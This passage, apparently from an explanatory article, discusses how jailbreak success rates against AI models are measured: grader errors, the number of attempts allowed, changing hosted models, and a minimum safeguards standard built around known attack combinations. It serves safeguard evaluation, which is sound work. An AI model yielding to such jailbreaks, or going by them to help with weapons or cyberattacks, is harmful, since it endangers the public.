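In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each truly fail half the time, and the judge grades 80% of each model's answers correctly. One model appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. FAR.AI's grader missed similar shares of real successes for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), so this problem probably didn't affect the comparison between those two.

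The rule for when to stop trying can affect the reported success rate more than the attack does. One published comparison reported an 89% success rate for a new method given 392 tries at each request and 31% for an older method given only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that choices about attempts and judges can change the conclusions from a single benchmark. Counting effort avoids part of this problem because every try adds to the total, but only if the total includes the hours of people who failed.

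The date matters because hosted models change. The Institute's six-hour result for GPT-5.5 applied to safeguards that OpenAI updated soon afterwards.

### A minimum standard in place of a price

Timm and colleagues published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard in July 2026. It requires that no known or easily found combination of the listed jailbreak techniques can reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Like UL's tests with a crew and hand tools, the standard specifies an attacker with limited means and tests whether the attack fails. It gives no figure in dollars or hours. Timm and colleagues say meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, but failing it means the developer has not used defences its competitors already have.

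Testing models against the same list of attack combinations avoids most of the difficulties with comparing effort, but developers can optimize for the list. Companies received the unredacted results before publication to help them improve their models, so a better score next time may partly reflect fixes for those particular combinations. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks change. Scores under a new version will be comparable with the old ones only if someone also runs the new list against the old models.

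The first step in the Institute's five-step process for evaluating safeguards is for developers to state the requirements their safeguards should meet. A developer could express a requirement in hours of testing, for example that nobody finds a universal jailbreak in 500 hours, but this would mean little unless the developer also specified who the testers were and how long each worked.
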